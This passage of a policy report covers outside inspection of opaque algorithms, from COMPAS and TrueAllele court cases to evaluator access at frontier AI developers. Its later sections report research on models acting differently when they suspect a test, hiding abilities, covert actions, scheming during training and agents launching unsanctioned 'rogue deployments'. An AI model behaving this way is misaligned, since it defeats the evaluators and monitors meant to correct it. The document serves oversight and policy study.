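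Wexler also points out that the privilege makes more sense in a dispute between two companies, where the side seeking the secret may be a competitor. A criminal defendant is unlikely to compete with the supplier. *Elevating Corporate Profits Over Individual Liberty*, an essay in the Houston Law Review, adds that judges in patent cases have generally limited such claims of secrecy, so criminal defendants should have an even stronger case for disclosure.

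Defenders of the privilege reply that companies will not invest if courts can order them to disclose their code. Wexler answers that judges can already reject abusive requests and order confidentiality, and that prizes or government grants could pay for some development. A program used in thousands of cases poses a harder problem, because it could attract thousands of requests, each of which adds a chance of a leak. Courts could let several defendants share one expert review, but a defendant may reasonably want their own expert.

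Public bodies do not always want openness either. Winters's *Layered Opacity* describes American governments that accept restrictive contract terms and withhold as many records as state law allows. According to Wexler's CV (2025), members of Congress have twice proposed the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, which would write Wexler's rule into federal law.

### Rudin's case for formulas simple enough to publish

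Cynthia Rudin, one of the computer scientists who tried to reconstruct the COMPAS formula from its scores, argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on formulas simple enough to publish and check by hand, as long as they predict about as well as complicated ones. Simple formulas often meet that condition for reoffending, and using them would avoid most of these disputes. A defendant could quickly check her example, three rules that predicted rearrest in Broward County about as accurately as COMPAS. The rules flag men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three.

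Suppliers can object that nobody would pay much for three rules. That matters less if a public body writes the formula, as the Home Office did with OGRS. A stronger objection is that some tasks, such as recognising a face or separating the DNA of four people, have no known short formula.

Publishing a formula also doesn't make it fair, because Chouldechova's identity applies to any imperfect tool, open or secret. Publication doesn't guarantee that the software applies the formula correctly, either. OxRec's weights were public, and the Dutch probation service still programmed one of them wrongly. Rudin's proposal would therefore make inspection much easier, but not unnecessary.

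### Loomis: a secret score at sentencing

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which were high for all three risks that COMPAS measured. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

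In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin denied Loomis a new sentencing hearing. He had argued that judges should never consider COMPAS scores at sentencing. Northpointe, which supplied COMPAS, would not reveal how it calculated the scores or how much weight it gave each factor, so Loomis could not check whether his own were accurate. Because he was asking for a new hearing, the court did not have to decide whether an expert could inspect the code in confidence.

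The court reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in his COMPAS report, and could argue that other information showed the scores were wrong. Northpointe's published guide explained that the scores depended largely on criminal history. The sentencing judge had seen only the same report as Loomis, and had said he would have passed the same sentence without it.

Checking the answers would not have revealed a fault like the one in OxRec, where an officer could enter every answer correctly and still get the wrong score. A defendant also gains little from the judge knowing as little about the formula as he does. The judge's statement about the sentence is a better reason for upholding it, but he made that statement only after Loomis had challenged the score.

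The court did require any sentencing report with COMPAS scores to carry these warnings:

- The supplier has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weights the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk people, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. (The court cited ProPublica's study, then seven weeks old.)
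- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Judges also may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence to give. The scores can't be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely in the community under supervision, and the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence without the scores.

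These limits are useful, but the warnings don't specify how far a judge should discount a score. The court said it could not assess the research itself. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it.

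### Pickett: the terms for reading TrueAllele's code

Some defendants have had more success when prosecutors wanted to use software as evidence of guilt. The rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing in Wisconsin, so the court in Loomis did not consider whether COMPAS met the standard for scientific evidence. But at a trial in New Jersey, the prosecution must show that a new scientific method is reliable before a jury can hear about it.

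In April 2017, police in Jersey City saw two men fire into a group of people, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along his route. The DNA from the gun was unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a private company. Its program, TrueAllele, identified Pickett as a source of DNA on both the gun and the mask.

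TrueAllele is a probabilistic genotyping program. It uses statistical models to work out which combinations of people's DNA could have produced a mixed or very small sample. It then reports a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(data, if the suspect contributed) / P(data, if an unrelated person contributed instead)

A likelihood ratio of one million means that the data are a million times more probable if the suspect contributed than if he did not. Reading it as the odds that he contributed is the prosecutor's fallacy. If, before the DNA result is considered, a million other people are each as likely as he is to have left the DNA, then the result makes the odds that he did only about even.

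The defence asked for the source code and the documents describing how the company had developed and tested it. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics and the prosecution's expert, replied that the code was immaterial to the case because the company had published its methods, people could test the program online, and over thirty validation studies and publications supported it. He said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and would value the code. He also said the code was about 170,000 lines long and estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read it.

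Cybergenetics did offer an inspection, and it relaxed some of its terms during the negotiations. *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), from the Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court, records what each side wanted:

| Issue | Cybergenetics and the prosecution | The defence |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Where the company chose; later, the prosecutor's office | A stand-alone computer supplied by the company |
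| Supervision | Someone present throughout; at first, video recording too | None specified |
| Devices | No phones, tablets or storage devices | Any software the review needed |
| Notes | Handwritten only; at first, the expert had to hand them over | Notes, extracts and screenshots of relevant lines |
| Penalty for a breach | An automatic $1 million, even for negligence, and $3 million of insurance cover | Civil and criminal sanctions for wilful breaches |

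Both sides would have excluded anyone with an interest in competing software. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer working for the defence, said he needed to run the code as well as read it, and to consult experts in fields such as biology and statistics. Perlin's estimate supports Adams, since nobody could properly check 170,000 lines by eye with only a pen.

The trial judge denied the request in June 2020, but the Appellate Division overruled him in February 2021. It found that nobody outside the company had checked whether TrueAllele's code did what its designers intended. Only seven of the 36 validation studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin had written six of those and advised on the seventh. Upturn, a non-profit that filed a brief, pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used in this case was newer than any version tested in the studies.

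Eighteen courts elsewhere had refused to let defendants examine the code. The New Jersey judges were not persuaded by those rulings, because the courts had relied largely on Perlin's testimony and studies, and then on one another's decisions. The judges also noted that courts often order the disclosure of source code in civil disputes. A federal court in California that hears some of the world's most valuable patent cases has a model protective order that lets experts print parts of the code and sets no financial penalty.

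The judges therefore ordered access to the code and to records of its design, testing, bugs and changes, under a protective order that the trial judge would write. They required any defendant seeking such access to show a particular need, make a specific request and explain how the court can protect the supplier's property.

Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reported that the ruling sent the case back to the trial court, where the judge still had to complete the reliability hearing. By then 22 months had passed since Perlin gave evidence, and the defence had not seen the code. The decision concerns new DNA software that prosecutors want to use at trial, so it would not directly help someone in Loomis's position.

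### What code reviews have found

The Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a DNA program built by the New York City medical examiner's office, strongly influenced the New Jersey judges. The office had used FST in thousands of prosecutions before a federal judge ordered it to produce the code. Adams reviewed the code and found that the program left some locations on the DNA out of the calculation without notice to the user. One instruction removed a row of data if a set of frequencies added up to more than 0.97.

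Programs of this kind normally calculate a ratio for each location and multiply them, so leaving out a location can change the result a lot. If three locations have ratios of 10, 20 and 0.1, the combined result is 20. Dropping the third, which points away from the suspect, raises the result to 200, while dropping only the second lowers it to 1. Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, two computer scientists who filed a brief in Pickett, said that FST's hidden function tended to overstate the case against defendants.

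Validation studies of FST had not exposed this. Someone who sees a ratio of 200 cannot tell that it should have been 20, because there is no independent true value to compare it with. The rule was also missing from the published descriptions of the program, and the programmers may have added it after a validation study. After the code came out, the medical examiner's office announced that it would phase out FST.

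Breath-testing devices are easier to check without access to their code, since a laboratory can compare a reading with a blood sample, but reading the code was still useful. In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's Supreme Court required Draeger to disclose the code of its Alcotest device for independent review. Defence lawyers who filed a brief in *Pickett* said the review found significant errors, two of which had affected how prosecutors used the results.

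The evidence from STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, is weaker than the judges first suggested. Early in the ruling they wrote that analysts discovered errors in STRmix after the supplier had to reveal its code. They later conceded that testing, not reading the code, had first detected the errors. They also described false results in 60 cases, but in a footnote they quoted a newspaper report that the original and corrected likelihood ratios appeared to be the same. Less than two weeks after the ruling, STRmix (2021) complained that some statements about its software in the briefs were incorrect.

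An evaluator should ideally both read the code and test the software, because the code can show which tests to run. Anyone who had seen FST's 0.97 rule could have prepared samples that triggered it and compared the results with and without the missing locations. Without the code, a tester would have found such samples only by luck.

### Whether published test results are enough

Outsiders might have less need for the code if suppliers and laboratories published enough test results. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found that the public validation data had too little detail, for example about laboratory protocols and conditions, for an outsider to judge how reliable these programs and the methods around them are. NIST had reached much the same conclusion in its 2021 draft.

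Several laboratories invited the NIST team to review their studies privately. The team declined because the public would then have to "trust the NIST authors" instead of the laboratory. This is a good argument for publishing the data, though a private review by people with no stake in the result is better than none.

More data would not have produced a single verdict on reliability. Butler and colleagues explain that a sample has no one true likelihood ratio, and that performance depends on the number of people in the mixture, the amount of DNA and other features of the sample. They still regard probabilistic genotyping as the best available tool for working out who contributed to a mixture, provided it has been validated on known samples as complex as those in the case.

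Source code shows what a program calculates, but not how much its results vary when laboratories analyse difficult samples. A defendant therefore needs the validation data as well as the code.

### Code, weights and documents at a frontier developer

Frontier developers rely for safety partly on ordinary code written by programmers, such as the software that routes messages through filters, records what agents do and scores safety tests. An evaluator could read this code as Adams read FST, and might find a similar fault, such as a filter that skips very long messages. Frontier developers also have bug reports, records of changes and internal test results, which closely resemble the documents that the New Jersey judges ordered Cybergenetics to produce. The terms that the defence proposed in Pickett would suit most of this material.

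Reading a frontier model's weights would reveal far less than reading source code, because no programmer wrote each weight for a purpose, as one wrote FST's 0.97 rule. Evaluators learn from weights by running experiments, such as recording the model's activations while it answers questions or retraining it briefly to see whether it stops refusing dangerous requests. A protective order that let an expert look at the weights but not compute with them would therefore be of little use. The order would have to provide computing power, suitable software and help from staff who know the system.

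Rudin's proposal does not transfer to frontier models, because nobody has a short formula that can write software or hold a conversation. It can still guide a public body's choice of tool. For example, a probation service that wants a reoffending score should not use a language model if a published formula predicts reoffending just as well.

A leak would also have different consequences. Cybergenetics may lose sales if someone leaks TrueAllele's code, and some people may change their answers if someone publishes a risk formula. But a person who steals a frontier model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters, train it to stop refusing and share copies that the developer cannot recall. A court could punish the thief but could not undo the harm to the public.

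It is therefore reasonable to protect weights more strictly than the New Jersey judges protected source code. Evaluators could run their experiments on the developer's machines, under its security controls, and take away the results but not a copy of the model. These restrictions should focus on preventing theft. Typing notes or consulting a biologist need not put the weights at risk, so a developer should have to give some other reason for forbidding either. Illinois's audit law will allow developers to restrict note-taking, although the New Jersey judges thought such restrictions could be impractical even for a review of ordinary code.

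The risk to the public also limits how far frontier evaluators can follow NIST's preference for open data. Publishing tests on mock DNA mixtures is harmless, but publishing a full record of a model's answers about making a pathogen might not be. Outsiders will sometimes have to trust the evaluators who have seen such material, which is a good reason to show it to more than one independent team.

Pickett's lawyers had leverage that an evaluator of a frontier model usually lacks, because the prosecution needed the court to accept TrueAllele's results and the judges could make disclosure a condition of using them. A regulator could create similar pressure by disregarding any safety claim if the developer would not show an independent evaluator the evidence for it. To get credit for a monitoring system that catches most sabotage by its agents, a developer would then have to show the evaluator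 the system's code, test results and record of missed cases. The evaluator might not need the model's weights to check that claim.

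## Choosing how deeply to look into a frontier model and its developer

An evaluator can check a developer's monitoring system by examining its code and logs and talking to staff, but may have to look inside a model to find out whether it is hiding an ability. Deeper access takes more of the developer's time and exposes more of its secrets, so an evaluator should be able to explain why a conclusion requires it. Two scales published in January 2026 help evaluators explain this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues grade an evaluator's access, and Brundage and colleagues grade the confidence that an audit supports.

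### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues add a category between black-box and white-box access, called grey-box access, which gives an evaluator limited use of a model's internals. For example, the evaluator may see log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). They may also be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples they choose). The researchers' scale combines access to the model with information about it and time to work on it.

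| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including the model's written reasoning and versions without refusals or filters | The model's hidden instructions, a list of safeguards and their performance, and the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 working days | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses |
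| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds a detailed description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 working days | How capable the model is when someone tries hard to draw its abilities out |
| AL3 | Adds full access to internal activations and to the filters themselves | Adds a breakdown of the training data, and full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days | Whether the model has abilities or tendencies that its answers do not reveal, and whether the developer's reported results are sound |

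Log-probabilities are especially useful for rare behaviour. Suppose a dangerous answer is four tokens long, and the model gives each token in turn a probability of 0.1. The chance of the whole answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. An evaluator who could only submit the question would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer. With log-probabilities, they can feed in the answer once and add up four numbers:

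log P(answer) = log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄

But the result covers only that exact wording, and a model could give the same information in thousands of ways. The evaluator still has to think of the answers worth checking. Fine-tuning helps with the different problem of a model refusing or underperforming, because further training may bring out an ability that no prompt had revealed.

More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. Without white-box access, an evaluator who has the whole training dataset may still miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. If white-box access lasts only three days, the evaluator will hardly have time to use it.

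In practice, outside evaluators have often had less access than AL1, the lowest level on this scale. For example, two of them had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is too short even for AL1. However, twenty working days of testing may delay a release, and the model may change so much in that time that the version tested differs from the one released. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a model whose weights the developer keeps private. They thought developers could clearly provide AL2.

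### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues start from the conclusion instead. Their AI Assurance Levels describe how much could still be wrong after an auditor has finished.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box tests of one system and, largely, the company's word | Abilities that need skilled prompting, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
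| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, internal records, interviews, and repeats of the company's own tests | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
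| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that they had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its own release rules. An AAL-3 auditor could say that the company had done no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. Someone who thinks the company would cheat whenever it could would still want AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues intend for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

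They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think that with heavy investment, AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

AL2 and AAL-2 both involve grey-box access, but AL2 is a level of access and AAL-2 is a level of assurance. An evaluator with AL3 access to one model might find a hidden ability in it and still know nothing about a stronger model that the company uses only internally. Their report would be good evidence about the first model but almost none about the company. Assurance also depends on the auditor's skill and independence, which no scale of access measures. At AAL-3, for example, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor.

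Auditors with good access can still lack the evidence they need. The auditors of iTrechter, the Dutch police algorithm, could inspect police records, but none showed how well it worked. An audit of a frontier developer could similarly give strong assurance about its release rules and weak assurance about its monitoring. An evaluator should therefore give a level of assurance for each conclusion, because a single grade for the whole audit would hide the difference.

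### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to routinely get white-box access when they test for deception. Its *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluation awareness has made black-box results too weak to support claims about whether a model might escape human control, even if evaluators can read the model's written reasoning.

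Some of the evidence comes from Apollo's work with OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers edited the model's reasoning partway through a task and measured how often it then took covert actions, such as hiding what it was doing. When they removed the passages suggesting that it was in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages into other runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

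This is good evidence that suspicion changes behaviour, because the task stayed the same. But the experiment required editing the model's reasoning, not access to its activations, so it supports deeper access in general more than white-box access in particular.

Apollo's other evidence bears more directly on activations. Anthropic found signs of awareness in 6.5% of cases when it examined the activations of its model Mythos Preview, compared with 0.8% when it looked only at what the model wrote. With a newer method that turns activations into text, it found such signs 16% of the time in cases where the model had written none. Anthropic produced these figures itself, and nobody has an independent record of what a model suspects to check them against, which is a reason to let outsiders repeat the work.

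Apollo also argues that training can suppress a model's statements more easily than its activations. This seems plausible today but may stop being true if developers train models against the same detectors.

Apollo makes three recommendations:

- Evaluators should get, at minimum, the model's raw reasoning, the ability to fine-tune it, versions with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools, and intermediate activations.
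- If a developer can turn down a model's awareness of being tested by altering its activations, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.
- Outside evaluators should get access equivalent to whatever the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well.

Apollo tests models for deception and would benefit from all three, but the case for equal access is strong regardless. With equal access, nobody has to decide in advance which technique works best. If a developer needed activations to conclude its model was safe, an outsider will probably need them to check that conclusion.

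### What embedded evaluators can examine

Even with complete access to a finished model, evaluators miss much of the risk. OpenAI reports that since GPT-4 it has invited outsiders to test early versions of its models before public release, but developers use models internally well before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

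In early 2026, METR tried an approach between a model test and an embedded assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their best internal models, shared the models' raw reasoning and answered a detailed questionnaire about internal use and monitoring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. No single model test could have supported that conclusion, because the conclusion depended partly on the companies' safeguards. But METR relied heavily on the companies' own answers about those safeguards.

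Embedded evaluators can check such answers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe three sources of evidence, each of which can expose gaps in the others. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a developer would catch an agent that misbehaved:

- Documents, such as the developer's test reports and incident logs, would give its own estimate of how many cases the monitoring catches.
- With access to infrastructure, the evaluator could run test cases through the live monitoring system and compare the results with that estimate.
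- Staff could explain who reads the alerts, how long it takes them, and which alerts they have learned to ignore.

The evaluator should have the same access as an employee who does similar risk assessments, or as a senior researcher on alignment (making models behave as intended). This standard is practical because nobody can list in advance every file that an assessment will need. However, it will not reveal anything that managers keep from their own risk team.

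Access during training could be particularly valuable. Signs of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal of its own, can increase partway through training but no longer be visible in the finished model. An evaluator could look for them in versions that the developer saved during training. Outsiders could also check how well the developer's own tests work. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite an Anthropic model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, although the company's automated alignment tests had not detected severe misalignment.

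They compare three ways to set the length of an assessment. A fixed period is the easiest to plan, but the evaluator may run out of time to follow up an interesting finding. A flexible period ends when the evaluator has answered agreed questions, though the two sides may disagree about when that is. With continuous access, the evaluator can watch systems change and check that fixes last, but needs permanent staff and may grow too close to the people they assess. Colleagues who work elsewhere can reduce that last risk by reviewing the findings.

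Charnock, Williams and colleagues prefer continuous access because frontier developers often change their models, tools and monitoring. That argument is convincing for monitoring, where a finding may be out of date within weeks. Periodic visits are probably enough for matters that change more slowly, such as how the board handles safety concerns.

### The first two engagements

In March 2026, METR ran a three-week pilot test of Anthropic's agent monitoring, in which one employee examined part of the system. The published account covers whether the monitors saw the relevant activity and recognised harmful behaviour, but does not mention any test of how quickly staff reviewed the alerts. METR and Anthropic had only tentative plans for a follow-up. The pilot could therefore show that the monitoring had weaknesses, but not how well the whole process would stop a misbehaving agent or whether it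 would still work a few months later.

The engagement at OpenAI was an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days instead of the planned two. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that OpenAI agreed to further visits so the investigators could clear up questions and fix limitations in earlier versions of their report.

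The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Three people could not read all this in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. That analysis cost about $400,000 in computing credits, as much as Brundage and colleagues had estimated for an entire AAL-1 audit.

The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They could study the reasons that agents had written down, but could not change one detail of the situation and rerun the model to test whether those reasons explained its behaviour. They also depended on OpenAI to assemble the data. They asked how it had done so and requested a fuller set of transcripts, to check for selection that could have biased their conclusions.

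On 28 July, METR published a list of what such investigations might need. The Decoder reported that the list included searching the training data to see how often similar incidents had happened during training. For the most thorough investigations, METR also wanted experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. Those experiments could be very expensive, whereas querying the model is a much smaller request.

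### What Anthropic and OpenAI did after promising access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for embedded evaluators. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Both companies have since given evaluators access, but on different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic has given the team's six members company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the team can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR will publish its results, although Anthropic can require some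 redactions.

On paper, this comes close to what Amodei promised, but six people are a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Anthropic has also chosen the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Accenture can supply far more staff than METR. But under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, and a joint programme this large makes that independence harder to demonstrate. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

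OpenAI announced its programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. The programme involves Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's protocols cover, among other things, the secure workspace, disputes, conversations with employees and conflicts of interest.

Two of the four have described narrower arrangements than Altman's pledge suggested:

- Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI under "scoped rules of access". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human oversight, whether tests can bring this out, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.
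- Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for understanding AI systems, will work on site for six weeks. It will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but agrees that the terms do not amount to employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI does not mention Altman's pledge and presents the programme as meeting the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI can plausibly claim to have kept the Accord's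 weaker commitment, but it has not yet kept Altman's.

The pilots may still produce valuable findings. Apollo's questions cover training, which neither earlier engagement did, and four months is long enough to redesign a test that fails. OpenAI has also agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI withholds something important, readers should be able to find out that the conclusions have a gap, even if they cannot learn what was withheld.

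### Developers' concerns and the controls that answer them

Developers have reason to worry about model theft, leaks of other secrets, legal exposure and lost staff time. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) offer a way to think about theft and leaks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote it for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with Google's support and input from 39 experts, some from AI developers.

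Hurel and colleagues' Access–Risk Matrix gives an indicative severity for each of seven risks under six types of access, from submitting queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure. They then suggest technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assign responsibility for them to the developer, the evaluator or both. The table below pairs the seven risks with controls mostly from the two papers by Charnock and colleagues.

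| Risk | Example | Suitable controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights | Weights stay on the developer's machines, and evaluators work through an interface or on site |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone uses the model's outputs to work out its design or imitate it | Query limits, activity logs, no bulk export of outputs |
| Model manipulation | Someone tampers with the model or its safeguards | Read-only access to live systems, experiments on a separate copy |
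| Safety bypass | A method of defeating the safeguards leaks | Secure storage, and access to the details only for those who need them |
| Accidental exposure | An evaluator overhears an unrelated trade secret | Separate workspace, company laptops, confidentiality agreement |
| Credential compromise | A thief steals an evaluator's login | Two-factor authentication, company-managed devices |
| Access persistence | An evaluator's account still works after they leave | Accounts that expire automatically |

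The matrix is useful because it ties each risk to a type of access. A developer may have good reasons to keep weights off an evaluator's computer, but those reasons do not justify refusing an interview or an incident log. The matrix also helps explain why an embedded assessment can be safer than a remote one. Evaluators who work on company machines do not need to send sensitive data or login details over the internet. They are more likely to see or overhear secrets unrelated to their work, though, and no software can erase what they remember. Vetting and cooling-off periods help reduce this risk, which developers also face when employees move to a competitor.

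Other fields already let outsiders inspect sensitive places. A bank under inspection by the European Central Bank has to provide a lockable room and read-only access to its systems. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can visit only agreed "strategic points" in a declared nuclear facility, and officials of the host state may accompany them. Similar restrictions might suit the systems that store a frontier model's weights, but they would work badly for an open-ended investigation because the evaluator could not follow a surprising finding past the agreed points.

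Some controls can also damage the assessment. Hurel and colleagues recommend least privilege, the principle that people should have only the access their task requires. This conflicts with employee-like access unless the developer and evaluator define the task broadly, for example as examining anything the internal risk team may examine. Activity logs deter theft, but they also show the developer what the evaluator is investigating. It would be better for the company's security staff to hold the logs and keep them from the managers whose work is under review. Escorts can also make employees less candid. An employee may not admit that nobody reads the alerts, for example, if the escort represents a manager.

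The matrix does not cover legal exposure. An evaluator may discover a failure that contradicts the developer's public claims, and a court may later demand the evaluator's notes. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An agreement can require the evaluator to tell the developer about such a demand where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. Charnock, Williams and colleagues accept that some risk will remain, because an assessment that could never embarrass the developer would offer little assurance. They also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before publication. Such clauses would make a favorable report much less informative, because readers could not know how many unfavorable ones went unpublished.

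As long as assessments are voluntary, a developer that invites scrutiny takes on legal risks that a more secretive rival avoids. Requiring all developers to undergo assessments would remove that disadvantage.

The demands on developers' staff time are easier to reduce. Standard contracts save negotiation, a single liaison can arrange interviews, and much of the preparation is like onboarding a new employee. Evaluators have a more serious shortage of staff. METR now takes part in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes, so one small organisation has to staff both, and each developer may worry about what METR learns from the other. Separate teams for each company would help limit that risk but leave METR even shorter of staff.

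### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues also point to nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps a continuous presence at those with assets over $500 billion.

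Nuclear plant inspection is close to what frontier AI evaluators want. Federal rules give resident inspectors the same immediate access as regular plant employees, subject to the same security and safety checks. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also publishes most of its inspection reports, whereas bank examination reports are generally confidential. If frontier AI oversight followed the banking model closely, the public would have to trust the examiners without seeing much of what they found.

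In both industries, inspectors have three advantages that METR lacks at Anthropic. The company cannot send them away, their agency can order it to fix a problem, and the company must pay fees towards the cost of supervision but does not choose who inspects it.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the comparison with bank supervision is misleading. Gyges writes that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and that some METR employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, as METR has disclosed. Gyges is right that METR is not a regulator, but an evaluator with no power to stop a training run can still find out that a safeguard does not work and tell the public. The lack of authority matters most after that, if the developer ignores the finding or ends the visit.

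Legal authority does not guarantee a good result either. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. Inspectors who spend years at one site may also come to see its problems as normal.

A nuclear inspector can check a plant against its licence and detailed technical rules. Anthropic says no standards yet exist even for what information evaluators embedded in a frontier AI developer should see, so these evaluators will often have to check the developer against its own promises.

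Criminal justice has inspectors with statutory powers, but they usually visit, examine a sample of cases or records, and leave. The nearest equivalent to a resident inspector in England and Wales is a prison's Independent Monitoring Board, whose members can enter any part of the prison at any time and see its records. They are volunteers who look at how the prison treats people, and they aren't expected to check the software used in setting a prisoner's security category.

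A resident evaluator could have caught the swapped formulas in OxRec at the start by recalculating a few scores. But risk tools change slowly, so a probation service does not need a resident evaluator for each one. It could get most of the benefit from an outside evaluator who has the right to return whenever the software changes.

Frontier developers change their systems too often for that to work, so the nuclear arrangement suits them better than it suits probation. They could voluntarily copy most of its access terms, as Anthropic has started to do, but only a legislature can take away their power to end the inspection.

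## Publishing findings and getting them acted on

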